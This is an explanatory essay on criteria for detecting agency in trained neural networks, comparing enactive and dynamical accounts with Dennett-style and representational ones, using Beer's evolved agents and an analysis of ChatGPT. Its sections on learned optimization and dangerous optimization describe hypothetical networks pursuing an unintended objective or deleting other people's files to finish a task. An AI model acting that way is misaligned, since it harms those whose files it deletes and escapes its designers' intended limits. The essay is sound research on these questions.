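# Detecting agency in trained networks: dynamical-systems and representational criteria compared

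## The question and the two families of criteria

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its own according to goals or norms. Biologists use the word for animals and sometimes for single cells, philosophers mostly for people, and computer scientists for almost any program that acts on its surroundings. They disagree about what a system needs to qualify. The disagreement matters for artificial neural networks because a network that pursues an outcome can keep going when something blocks it, so it can do harm in a different way from a program that merely breaks down.

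Which of these three systems has a goal: a bacterium, a thermostat, or a trained network? The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a roughly straight line for a moment, tumbles into a random new direction, and sets off again. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so over many runs it drifts toward higher concentrations. A thermostat switches a boiler on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off again when the room is warm enough. A trained network steers a simulated figure through a maze to the door almost every time. Each system reaches a result, and usually still reaches it after a small disturbance.

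Criteria for detecting agency in trained networks fall into two families. One comes from dynamical-systems theory, which studies how things change over time, and from enactive theory, which traces mind back to the activity by which living things sustain themselves. The other comes from computational theories of mind and from the view that a thing has beliefs and goals when we can predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. Both concern goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome, but they differ on what else an agent must have and where to look for it.

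### What training leaves open

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, and its activations are the values the units take for a given input. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. If the network's outputs are actions, the rule that maps observations to actions is called its policy. Engineers choose a score, such as one point for reaching a door, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to raise that score, so nobody writes the policy by hand.

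High scores at the end of training show that the algorithm found weights that work, but not how they work. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A designer searched through possible tools to find one that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They use the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense. The trained network may be one too, or it may be closer to the bottle cap.

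If the network is an optimizer, its objective is also uncertain, because no programmer specified it. Training settled on some internal objective that went with good scores. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective and contrast it with the base objective, the score that the training algorithm works to raise. In their toy example, every door in a set of training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. If the doors are then painted blue and red objects are added, one network may go to the blue doors while another, with the same training record, navigates just as skilfully to the red objects. The second network is worrying because it is still competent enough to reach the wrong place efficiently, whereas a network that could no longer navigate would merely be useless. A third network could have the same training record without planning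 at all, relying only on habits such as following the left-hand wall.

### Dynamics, self-maintenance and norms

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how that state changes over time. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given starting state, and an attractor is a state or set of states that the system moves toward from many starting points. In a room with a thermostat, the attractor is a narrow band of temperatures around 20 degrees. If someone opens a window for five minutes, the temperature leaves the band and then returns. Returning to an attractor can look like pursuing a goal even in a system that hardly anyone would say wants anything. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl, for example, rolls back to its attractor at the bottom. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that in agents, goals take the place that equilibria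 hold in other physical systems, and norms take the place of laws. If so, finding an attractor is not enough to show that a system has a goal.

Organisms and robots do not change in isolation, so the theory also needs the idea of coupling. Write $S$ for the state of a system and $E$ for the state of its environment. The two are coupled when the rate of change of each depends on both:

$$dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)$$

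$$dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)$$

Here $Q$ stands for the conditions of the exchange, such as the stiffness of a limb or the slope of the ground. The equations can describe a cell and its pond, a thermostat and its room, or the maze network and its maze, but nothing in them marks one side as the agent.

Enactive theorists try to supply the mark of agency, starting from autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together to keep reacting. The cell would fall apart if this activity stopped, whereas a thermostat stays intact when unplugged. Enactive theorists call the cell's dependence on its own activity precariousness.

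Precariousness is meant to explain how things can go better or worse for a system without an outside observer judging. Autopoiesis alone cannot explain this, because a cell either continues to produce itself or does not. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting toward the limits of its survival and to counteract the drift before it reaches them. Adaptivity allows for degrees between persisting and perishing. Because of such additions, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) find the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading. They describe the later theory as an extension of Maturana and Varela's framework, or perhaps a departure from it.

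The version that philosophers have since applied to machines comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). It starts with the loose idea of a system doing something by itself according to norms, and draws three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. A bacterium does this by making its own membrane. A desk, lamp and papers form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues take much the same view of robots, whose unity comes from mechanical joints and their builders' purposes.

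Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues define this in terms of modulation: for some stretch of time $T$, the system changes some of the conditions $p$ on which its coupling with the environment depends. Neither energy nor statistical influence works as a test. A gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy, and a person who dives off a cliff looks nearly the same in mid-air as one who falls off it.

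$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

A diver's muscles change the conditions of the diver's interaction with the environment at the edge of a cliff. A bacterium does the same when it alters the rotation of its flagella and so changes what it will encounter next, whereas a cell that only takes in water by osmosis does not. The proposal's authors admit a weakness, which is that the modeller can often choose whether to treat a quantity as a condition or as another variable. A thermostat changes the flow of heat into a room by throwing a switch, and it is not obvious that it fails the criterion.

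The thermostat does fail on normativity, which requires a system to regulate its exchanges with its environment by a norm that it generates itself. Its 20-degree target was set by a person. A bacterium generates its own norm through its metabolism. It needs sugar to keep its reactions going, so swimming toward sugar can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the cell. A Parkinsonian tremor comes from the patient's own body but is still not an action, because no norm of the patient's governs it.

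On this account, an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. An organization is autonomous if it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. This definition does not mention cells, so being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, and Barandiaran and colleagues think that patterns of brain activity or social habits might also qualify. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea for habits in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A habit strengthens the neural and bodily structures that produce it. One habit alone resembles a parasite more than a subject, but a web of habits that depend on one another can have its own conditions of survival, and goals are then transient attractors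 within the web.

A machine without a metabolism could therefore qualify as an agent in principle. But Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as those optimized according to an externally fixed function. Engineers train networks in roughly this way. By this standard, the maze network is not an agent, however reliably it finds doors. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about ChatGPT.

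The bacterium is a less clear example than it seems. Barandiaran and colleagues describe one whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they hold that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest of the system, acts on that system as an external constraint. Swimming machinery that ran the same way in a starving cell and a well-fed one would therefore be a doubtful case, and they leave open how to classify reflexes in general. Barrett asks a more basic question, whether appealing to self-maintenance brings real purpose back into biology or only explains in a more sophisticated way why organisms seem to have it. If it only explains the appearance of purpose, enactive criteria still pick out an interesting class of systems, but the contrast between a cell's "own" norm and a borrowed one matters less.

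Anyone can use the mathematics without the biology. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer, whose definition Barandiaran and colleagues quote, required only a body, a lasting engagement with the surroundings, and behaviour that serves some goal, which may come from inside or outside the system. He did not require self-production. Similarly, without deciding whether the maze network maintains itself, a researcher can look for attractors in its activations, or in the loop it forms with the maze, and learn when the figure will turn back toward the door after a push.

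### Prediction and representation

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from three ways of predicting what an object will do. In the physical stance, one works from the object's make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance takes less work. One assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock, without caring whether it contains springs or chips. The intentional stance often takes even less. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes. Against a chess program, this is often the only practical method. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the full sense of the word.

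The obvious objection is that everything now qualifies as an agent. Dennett grants that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that attributing these beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew it would stay put and chose them to fit. Hubinger and colleagues face the same problem when they define an objective by behaviour alone, since one can always credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

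The thermostat is harder to dismiss because the intentional stance does predict something about it. Dennett counts it as a believer, with perhaps half a dozen thin beliefs. If the same device is wired to a water tank, its "belief that the room is cold" becomes a belief about the water level. As a system gains more senses and abilities, fewer such substitutions work, and its states come to be about something in particular. Dennett sees only differences of degree between the thermostat and these richer systems. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single physiological account covers just those cases, so "it wants food" unites facts that a mechanical account leaves separate. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism already covers every case, so talk of wanting unites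 nothing further.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that beliefs of this kind are real patterns in behaviour and don't exist only in the eye of the predictor. Its test is borrowed from information theory. Imagine a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, with some dots flipped at random. One can transmit it dot by dot, using 900 bits, or send "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". If the second message is shorter, the bars are a real pattern in the data, whether or not anyone has noticed them. If so many dots are flipped that listing the exceptions makes the second message at least as long as the first, that description captures no pattern. On this view, beliefs and desires are real in the same way, because they compress behaviour enormously. Predicting that a person will duck when someone throws a brick takes a moment from the intentional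 stance and is hopeless from physics. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on the related idea of predictive gain.

Whether a system's behaviour shows a pattern is a separate question from whether there is a matching pattern inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett treats the existence of such structures as a separate empirical hypothesis, which could be false even if the intentional stance works. In 1981 he expected some version of the hypothesis, loosely interpreted, to prove correct. Ten years later he was arguing for an alternative, in which many small processes together produce orderly behaviour without a similarly orderly structure inside the system.

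For trained networks the difference is practical, since researchers can record every activation and look for representations, which are internal states that carry information about something and that the network uses to stand for it. Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, calls a view instrumentalist if it treats having a representation as displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, and realist if it requires actual internal states. (Dennett calls himself a mild realist because the patterns are real, but his intentional stance still inspires accounts that are instrumentalist in Shea's sense.) Shea points out that instrumentalist accounts already require coherence, because behaviour that constantly undermined itself would not support attributing a goal. On a realist account, a system could represent several goals, calculate well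 about each, and still act sometimes for one and sometimes against it, like a diner who alternately gorges at the buffet and worries about what friends will think. Shea therefore argues that realists should also require a mechanism that trades goals off in a fairly stable way. Finding a goal represented in a network's activations would then not by itself show that the network's behaviour as a whole serves that goal.

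In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency as a profile along five dimensions rather than choosing a single test. The minimal form of goal-directedness is Dung's version of the intentional stance. Bacteria and chess programs have it, but pocket calculators do not, because there is no state that a calculator keeps seeking out. A more demanding form requires the system to represent how good an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and to combine the two when choosing. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human in between. Planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and intentionality means acting for reasons that the system can reflect on and endorse or reject. Two systems can therefore have different profiles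 without either being "more" of an agent. A language model that only returns text has little efficacy, but connecting it to a web browser and a command line increases its efficacy without changing its weights. A profile is useful to anyone concerned with harm because it shows this change, which a single yes or no would hide.

### Dangerous optimization

Dangerous optimization is the effective pursuit of an outcome, despite obstacles, in a way that violates limits or harms interests the system's designers meant it to respect, whoever set the goal. Hubinger and colleagues did much to shape the current form of this worry about trained networks. They describe two hazards. Training might produce a powerful optimizer that nobody asked for, which then takes extreme actions outside its intended scope. The optimizer might also have the wrong objective, as with the network that goes to red objects.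 The definition also covers a network that pursues exactly the task its user typed in but destroys other people's files because they are in its way.

The definition does not require agency in any sense, so it is an open question whether tests of agency detect the danger. The enactive criteria, for example, exclude a system whose goal came from engineers, but a network may pursue such a goal past obstacles just as persistently as one it generated itself.

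A criterion for predicting danger should miss few dangerous systems, raise few false alarms, and identify the danger before harm occurs. The first two goals conflict. If we flagged every system with an attractor, we would miss very few dangerous systems, but we would also flag a marble in a bowl. Requiring self-production would exclude the marble and the thermostat, but it might also exclude every dangerous network.

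Two interpretations of an agent can predict its behavior about equally well for years and still disagree about a crucial action. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions have been about equally successful, but Brown's interpretation predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's does not. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation was right. The maze networks are an easier case, because "it wants doors" and "it wants red things" predict different behavior once someone paints a door blue. But someone has to think of that test before the network leaves the laboratory. Reading the objective from the activations would not depend on thinking of the right test, but researchers would need to know what an objective looks like in the activations. Hubinger and colleagues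 leave open whether internal search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a network to pursue a coherent goal.

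## An evolved network explained in two ways

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed even when the fire burns unevenly or the load changes. A spindle turns with the engine. Two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end, hang from the spindle, and a linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve, and the engine slows down. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

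In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the steam-engine governor to argue against the view that minds are computers. A computer built to do the governor's job would probably measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor gets the same result without this sequence of steps. Van Gelder suggested that a mind might work more like a governor than like a computer, though he did not claim that the governor thinks.

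The arms move according to this equation:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, $\omega$ is the engine's speed, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. The term with $\omega$ is the outward push from the spinning, where $n$ is a constant for the gearing between engine and spindle. The term with $g$ is gravity pulling the arms back down, and $l$ is their length. The last term is friction at the hinges, without which the arms would never stop swinging. Once the arms settle, the acceleration and the friction are both zero, and for any speed high enough to lift the arms the equation reduces to $\cos\theta = g/(l\,n^2\omega^2)$. A faster engine therefore holds the arms higher. A second equation, which van Gelder only sketched, gives the change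 in engine speed. That change depends on the valve, and therefore on $\theta$, so the governor and engine are coupled.

Van Gelder argued against calling the angle of the arms a representation of the engine's speed. The angle matches the speed only after the arms have settled. Until then, the arms and the speed are continuously changing each other, and van Gelder thought that "standing for" was too simple a relation to describe this. The motion also doesn't divide into separate steps that could be called operations on symbols. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed. He has a point, since the valve responds to the arms, and this response is useful only because the arms carry information about the speed. But calling the angle a representation doesn't help someone who already has the equations predict what the governor will do.

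*Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, objects to a different step. Differential equations describe the governor well, but this does not mean that every adequate description must use them, or that a representational description is too simple for every purpose.

Later, van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, summarised the general view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. This claim cannot serve as a test for agents, because marbles and steam engines are dynamical systems too. Even Beer, a leading builder of dynamical models, holds in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. A better test case would be a system that is small enough to analyse completely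 but whose task seems to require memory and comparison.

### A network that compares two objects

Beer has spent much of his career building such systems. Gallagher and Beer, in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks*, use the phrase "minimally cognitive behavior" for the simplest behaviour that raises cognitively interesting questions. Their simulated agent slides left and right along a line while objects fall toward it from above. A continuous-time recurrent neural network controls it. Each neuron $i$ has a state $y_i$ that changes as follows:

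$$\tau_i\frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + b_j) + s\,I_i(t)$$

The term $-y_i$ makes the state decay toward zero when nothing drives it. The sum is the total input from the other neurons, where $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $b_j$ is a bias that sets how easily neuron $j$ turns on. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1. $I_i(t)$ is the input from the sensors, $s$ is its strength, and the time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. "Recurrent" means that the connections form loops, so the network's present state depends on earlier sensor input and the network can retain information without a separate memory store.

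An evolutionary algorithm finds the weights, biases and time constants. It scores a population of random networks on the task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. A network can score well with a crude method. In one of Gallagher and Beer's experiments, agents had to catch an object even though their sensors shut off as soon as they began to move. Two of three runs produced agents that could do this fairly well. One of the two had apparently memorised a handful of landing spots and could not aim between them. Its average squared miss was lower than the other agent's on the six starting positions used in training (165 against 223) but higher on 2,000 random ones (238 against 139). Gallagher and Beer did not know where either agent stored the remembered position, or whether any neuron or group of neurons represented it.

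Beer and Paul Williams (2015) answered that kind of question for a harder task. The agent watches one object fall, then must catch a second falling object if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the agent has to choose, so some trace of its size must remain somewhere. Beer and Williams analysed one evolved agent twice, once with information theory and once with dynamical systems theory.

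### Following the information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X:Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, in bits, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. If the first object can have four equally likely sizes, the uncertainty about its size is two bits. A neuron that settles at a different value for each size carries both bits, while a neuron that only separates the two large sizes from the two small ones carries one.

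Beer and Williams calculated the mutual information at each moment, over many trials with different objects, instead of the single figure for a whole recording that researchers often calculate. This let them follow information about the first object's size from neuron to neuron and see which neurons still held it after the object had gone. Williams and Beer had already tried this approach in 2010 on a similar task. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) recounts that the state of one neuron tracked the first object's size. Information about size in that neuron rose suddenly and later fell away, and then information about the objects' *relative* size rose quickly. This order makes sense, because an agent that has settled which object is smaller no longer needs to keep either size.

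Some agents kept the size of the first object in their position rather than in their network. Candadai (2021) reviews this work in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool to understand the neural basis of behaviors* and describes agents that moved away from the first object by a distance that depended on its size. Their position then carried nearly perfect information about the size, and they were about as accurate as the agents that used other strategies. Beer confirms in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* that both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolved. A researcher who recorded every neuron of an embodied agent but ignored its position could wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the first object.

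### Following the attractors

The dynamical explanation describes how the network's state changes over time, without referring to information. If a network has three neurons, its state at any moment is a point in a three-dimensional space, and a trial is a path through that space. Objects of different sizes move the point to different places, so when the second object appears, the network starts from a region that depends on the first one's size.

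Early in the second object's fall, all the paths head toward a single attractor. As the object approaches, the network's input changes and the attractors change with it, until there are two, one leading to catching and the other to avoiding. The paths then separate into two bundles. Such a qualitative change in a system's attractors is called a bifurcation. In the 2010 agent it was a saddle-node bifurcation, in which an attractor appears or vanishes together with an unstable equilibrium. While both exist, the unstable equilibrium lies on the border between states that move to one attractor and states that move to the other.

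The second object's properties determine when and where the bifurcation happens, and the first object's size influences which side of the border the network is on at that time. Together these determine whether another neuron switches on or off, and so whether the agent catches or avoids the second object. In effect the agent compares the two sizes, though this account includes no step that subtracts one from the other.

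To speak of attractors here is to simplify, because the network's input never stays still. The object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving. One could treat the network, the body and the object as a single large system with one fixed rule, but the split between catching and avoiding would then be hard to see. Beer and Williams used a quasistatic approximation instead. Write the network's equation as $dy/dt = F(y, I(t))$. Freeze the input at its value at some moment $t_0$ and solve

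$$F(y, I(t_0)) = 0$$

The solutions are the states in which the network could rest if the input stopped changing, and the stable ones are the attractors for that instant. Repeating this at successive moments gives a series of snapshots of the attractors, on which one can plot the network's actual path. The network may never reach an attractor, since the attractors shift or vanish first, but they explain its direction at each moment.

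The snapshots also show how the two analyses are related. One neuron carries the most information about relative size when the catching and avoiding paths are furthest apart. This is expected, since a neuron can carry information about a difference between trials only if its state differs between them. But the analyses aren't interchangeable, because a path describes a single trial while mutual information is calculated over a set of trials. If a neuron reads 0.7 in one trial, we can't measure the information it carries without its readings from other trials. Beer describes the two theories as distinct mathematical lenses applicable to any system, and sees no need to decide which is right.

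### Choices in the dynamical model

Van Gelder contrasted a smooth, undivided process with a computational description that cuts it into pieces. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* argues that dynamical models also divide what they describe. The equation for the governor's arms treats the engine's speed $\omega$ as fixed, although the governor's purpose is to change it. Van Gelder introduced the equation by imagining the arms disconnected from the valve, which is a quasistatic approximation. Beer and Williams likewise held the sensory input fixed, and treated the agent and its environment as two systems when they could have modelled them as one. Anyone defending a dynamical model has to justify such decisions about how to represent the agent, just as anyone defending a computational model does.

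A 2007 experiment by Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer shows how close the two kinds of model can come. Their agents had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them shut for inedible food. A smell indicated which kind was coming, but the experimenters switched the meanings of the two smells without warning, so an agent had to relearn them from reward and punishment. The simplest successful networks had three neurons. The researchers recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. These states fell into clusters, so the researchers could describe the network as a finite state machine, one of the simplest kinds of computer, with a short list of discrete states and rules for moving between them.

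They wrote both that the machine "merely" summarised the circuit's normal operation and that the circuit implemented it, so it is unclear whether they discovered a computer in the network or only summarised the network as one. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity* mostly favours discovery, because the discrete states correspond to attractors that the dynamical analysis had already found. The governor has no comparable states. It always returns to a single equilibrium, so dividing its motion into steps would be of little use. Van Gelder may have been right about the governor but wrong to expect the lesson to apply to systems that remember and choose.

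Philosophers have also doubted whether dynamical models explain anything. Their usual example is a model of people wagging both index fingers. At low speeds people can keep up either of two patterns, with the fingers mirroring each other or moving in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speeds only the mirrored pattern is stable. If $\phi$ is the difference in phase between the fingers, a single equation captures this:

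$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

The ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. Above 0.25 both patterns are attractors, and below it the parallel one disappears. The model predicts the switch, but it includes no nerves or muscles, and critics complain that it only describes what it should explain. In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) accepts that some dynamical models work like this, but not that all do. Others describe a mechanism, with parts whose activities together produce the behaviour, and Zednik thinks it may be possible to search these for representations. One of his examples is one of Beer's earlier agents.

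### What the agent does not know

In 2003 Beer published an analysis of an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. According to *May We Have Your Attention*, it covers first the entire system of brain, body and environment, then the agent and the environment as separate, interacting systems, and finally the properties of individual neurons. Beer concluded that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises over time, when the network is in its particular body and in the surroundings where it evolved, and that in a real sense the network itself does not "know" one from the other. Beer also placed the moment of decision very late, just before the agent has to act, because until then the agent could still go the other way.

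In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Clark admires the analysis and asks how it would apply to a child playing the same game. The child might move toward a diamond, realise at once that this is a mistake, and be unable to stop in time. Clark compares this to reading a "Do Not Flush" sign on a broken toilet, understanding it, and flushing anyway. In such cases a person judges one way and acts another. Beer's agent cannot do this because it uses the same few neurons for both, so its movements are the only evidence of what it has judged. Clark also disagrees that the decision happens late. People make firm decisions and later change them, and we don't usually conclude that they had not decided.

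Clark accepts that representations can be outside the brain, as when a person represents a number on their fingers or on paper. He worries that if we treat neurons, limbs and falling objects as interchangeable variables, we lose the difference between what affects an action directly and what affects it by changing what the agent believes. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, value Beer's models because they correct assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations, a reason Clark could accept. But showing that one agent can sort circles from diamonds without knowing the difference doesn't establish that every agent sorts them that way.

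The distinction matters for dangerous optimization. A network that deletes someone's files because it has no information about who owns them needs a different remedy from one that has this information and deletes them anyway, even if the two have behaved identically in every test so far.

### Putting a number on representation

Could one measure how much a network represents? Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure called $R$. Let $E$ be the state of the environment, $S$ the state of the sensors and $M$ the internal state of the agent, which here includes its outputs. Then

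$$R = I(E:M\,|\,S)$$

$R$ is the information that the internal state shares with the environment beyond what the sensors supply. Conditioning on $S$ excludes devices like cameras. A camera's internal state closely matches the scene in front of it, but its $R$ is zero because the state only copies what comes through the lens. An agent that remembers an object it can no longer see has a positive $R$.

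Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a task similar to Beer's. Blocks fall diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent must catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four sensors with a blind gap in the middle, and only three of the eight patterns they can produce identify the block's size. The agent therefore has to combine what it senses at different times. It must also anticipate where the block will land. The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, each with 16 nodes, for 10,000 generations in 200 separate runs. One was an artificial neural network, and the other was what they call a Markov brain, in this case a network of logic gates.

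Average $R$ rose over the generations in both kinds, and it rose further in the Markov brains. Eighteen Markov brains reached a perfect score, while the best neural network chose correctly 77 times out of 80. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher $R$ tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the correlation among neural networks was not significant (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks have more trouble forming memories because each unit performs only a limited operation. If so, $R$ is a poor guide to how well neural networks, the kind most engineers train, will perform.

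$R$ also depends on which facts about the world the experimenters choose. The simulated world had 1,600 possible states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no facts: whether a sensor was active, which side the block was on, how big it was and which way it was moving. They admit that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. If a network kept track of something else, $R$ would not include it. $R$ would also miss the size of an object if an agent stored it in its own position, since $M$ covers only what is inside the agent. A network with a high $R$ can still be hard to understand. Marstaller and colleagues reduced one perfect Markov brain to eight formulas in Boolean logic, and still describe designs of this kind as opaque.

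### Whether the choice matters for agency

Both explanations of Beer and Williams's network are true, and most criteria of agency give the same answer whichever one a researcher prefers. On the enactive account, the network is not an agent, because the experimenters fixed the score that it evolved to raise, and tracing its information or its attractors does not make that norm its own. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* argues from the enactive side that dynamical tools help to explain how cognitive agents work, but not what makes something cognitive. It attributes cognition to a self-sustaining web much like Barandiaran and Rama's web of habits. On Dennett's account, the network may count as an agent, at least in a thin sense. "It wants the smaller object and remembers how big the last one was" predicts the agent's choices well, even if the agent's position stores the memory.

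By contrast, whether a network meets a criterion that requires particular internal states depends on what an analysis finds. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search through options, and the more demanding form of goal-directedness in Dung's profile requires a system to represent how good an outcome is. Beer and Williams's network retains a trace of one object's size, and its state then moves toward one of two outcomes. Neither explanation needs a step in which the network compares the results of catching and avoiding, so the network is closer to the bottle cap than to a planner. If there had been such a step, either kind of mathematics might have revealed it, as a set of states that the network passes through before acting or as information about actions not yet taken. Researchers have since looked for roughly this kind of evidence in much larger game-playing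 networks.

The choice of explanation makes more difference to what one can predict and change. Gallagher and Beer also evolved an agent with a leg, which sometimes paused between steps on its way to an object. Only five of its fifteen sensors affected its behaviour, and it paused when the object was in a gap between them. Anyone who knows this can predict where the agent will pause next, but an observer might take the pauses for hesitation and have no way to predict them.

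Suppose someone wanted to make Beer and Williams's agent catch an object that it would otherwise avoid. They could use the information analysis to choose a candidate neuron to alter, but a neuron can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. With the dynamical model, they could calculate how far to push the neuron and by when, because the network recovers from a small push once the paths have separated. In an agent that keeps the size in its position, altering that neuron might achieve nothing, and they would have to move the agent instead.

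## ChatGPT tested against the enactive conditions for agency

Beer and Williams could follow every neuron in their evolved network. Nobody can yet do this for ChatGPT, but the enactive criteria don't require it. Applying them depends on knowing what keeps a system in existence, where its norms come from and what starts its activity, and much of this follows from the system's general design. Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to ChatGPT in a paper posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. They concluded that it fails individuality and normativity and only partly meets interactional asymmetry.

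Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a language model can easily count as an agent under a different theory, in which a mind is something that draws inferences from representations of the world. The model can't see the rain, but like someone who reads about it in a newspaper, it can conclude that an umbrella would be useful. They object that this theory counts too many things as agents, because an action is more than an output. For example, someone who reaches for a bicycle is acting, unlike someone the wind blows into it.

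### How ChatGPT produces a reply

Their worked example is GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose basic design most later models share. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers. The lists pass through 96 blocks in sequence. In each block, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens' lists, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A network with this design is called a transformer. After the last block, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

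The model's weights don't change as it generates text, and only the text carries over from one token to the next. (Software usually stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.) If a user asks GPT-3 to think of a number and keep it secret, the model has nowhere to store one, so no number exists until it writes one down. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

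GPT-3 learned to predict the next token by training on about 300 billion tokens of text. A number called the loss measured how wrong its predictions were. Developers usually train a chatbot further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

### The three verdicts

Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings by sustaining itself. ChatGPT depends on people for its existence and upkeep, and answering questions does not change its weights. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model's blocks, the fixed set of operations that transform the text, or the chips, which work the same way whatever they process and stay intact when they process nothing. None of these sustains itself, so ChatGPT does not meet the individuality condition.

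ChatGPT also fails the normativity condition, which requires norms that come from the system's own precariousness. ChatGPT does not break down if it answers badly, and its developers decided what would count as a good output when they chose the loss and collected the ratings. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find its own mistake when a user asks it to check its work, but otherwise carries on without correcting it.

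Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be an active source of its interactions, but ChatGPT starts only when prompted, and each output follows from the text so far, with some randomness. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to rolling down a hill. But the model also reshapes the hill as it goes, because every token it writes becomes part of its next input. Developers strengthen this effect when they give a model a longer memory, have it plan before acting or review its own output, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or set several models to work together. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore conclude that ChatGPT partly meets the condition.

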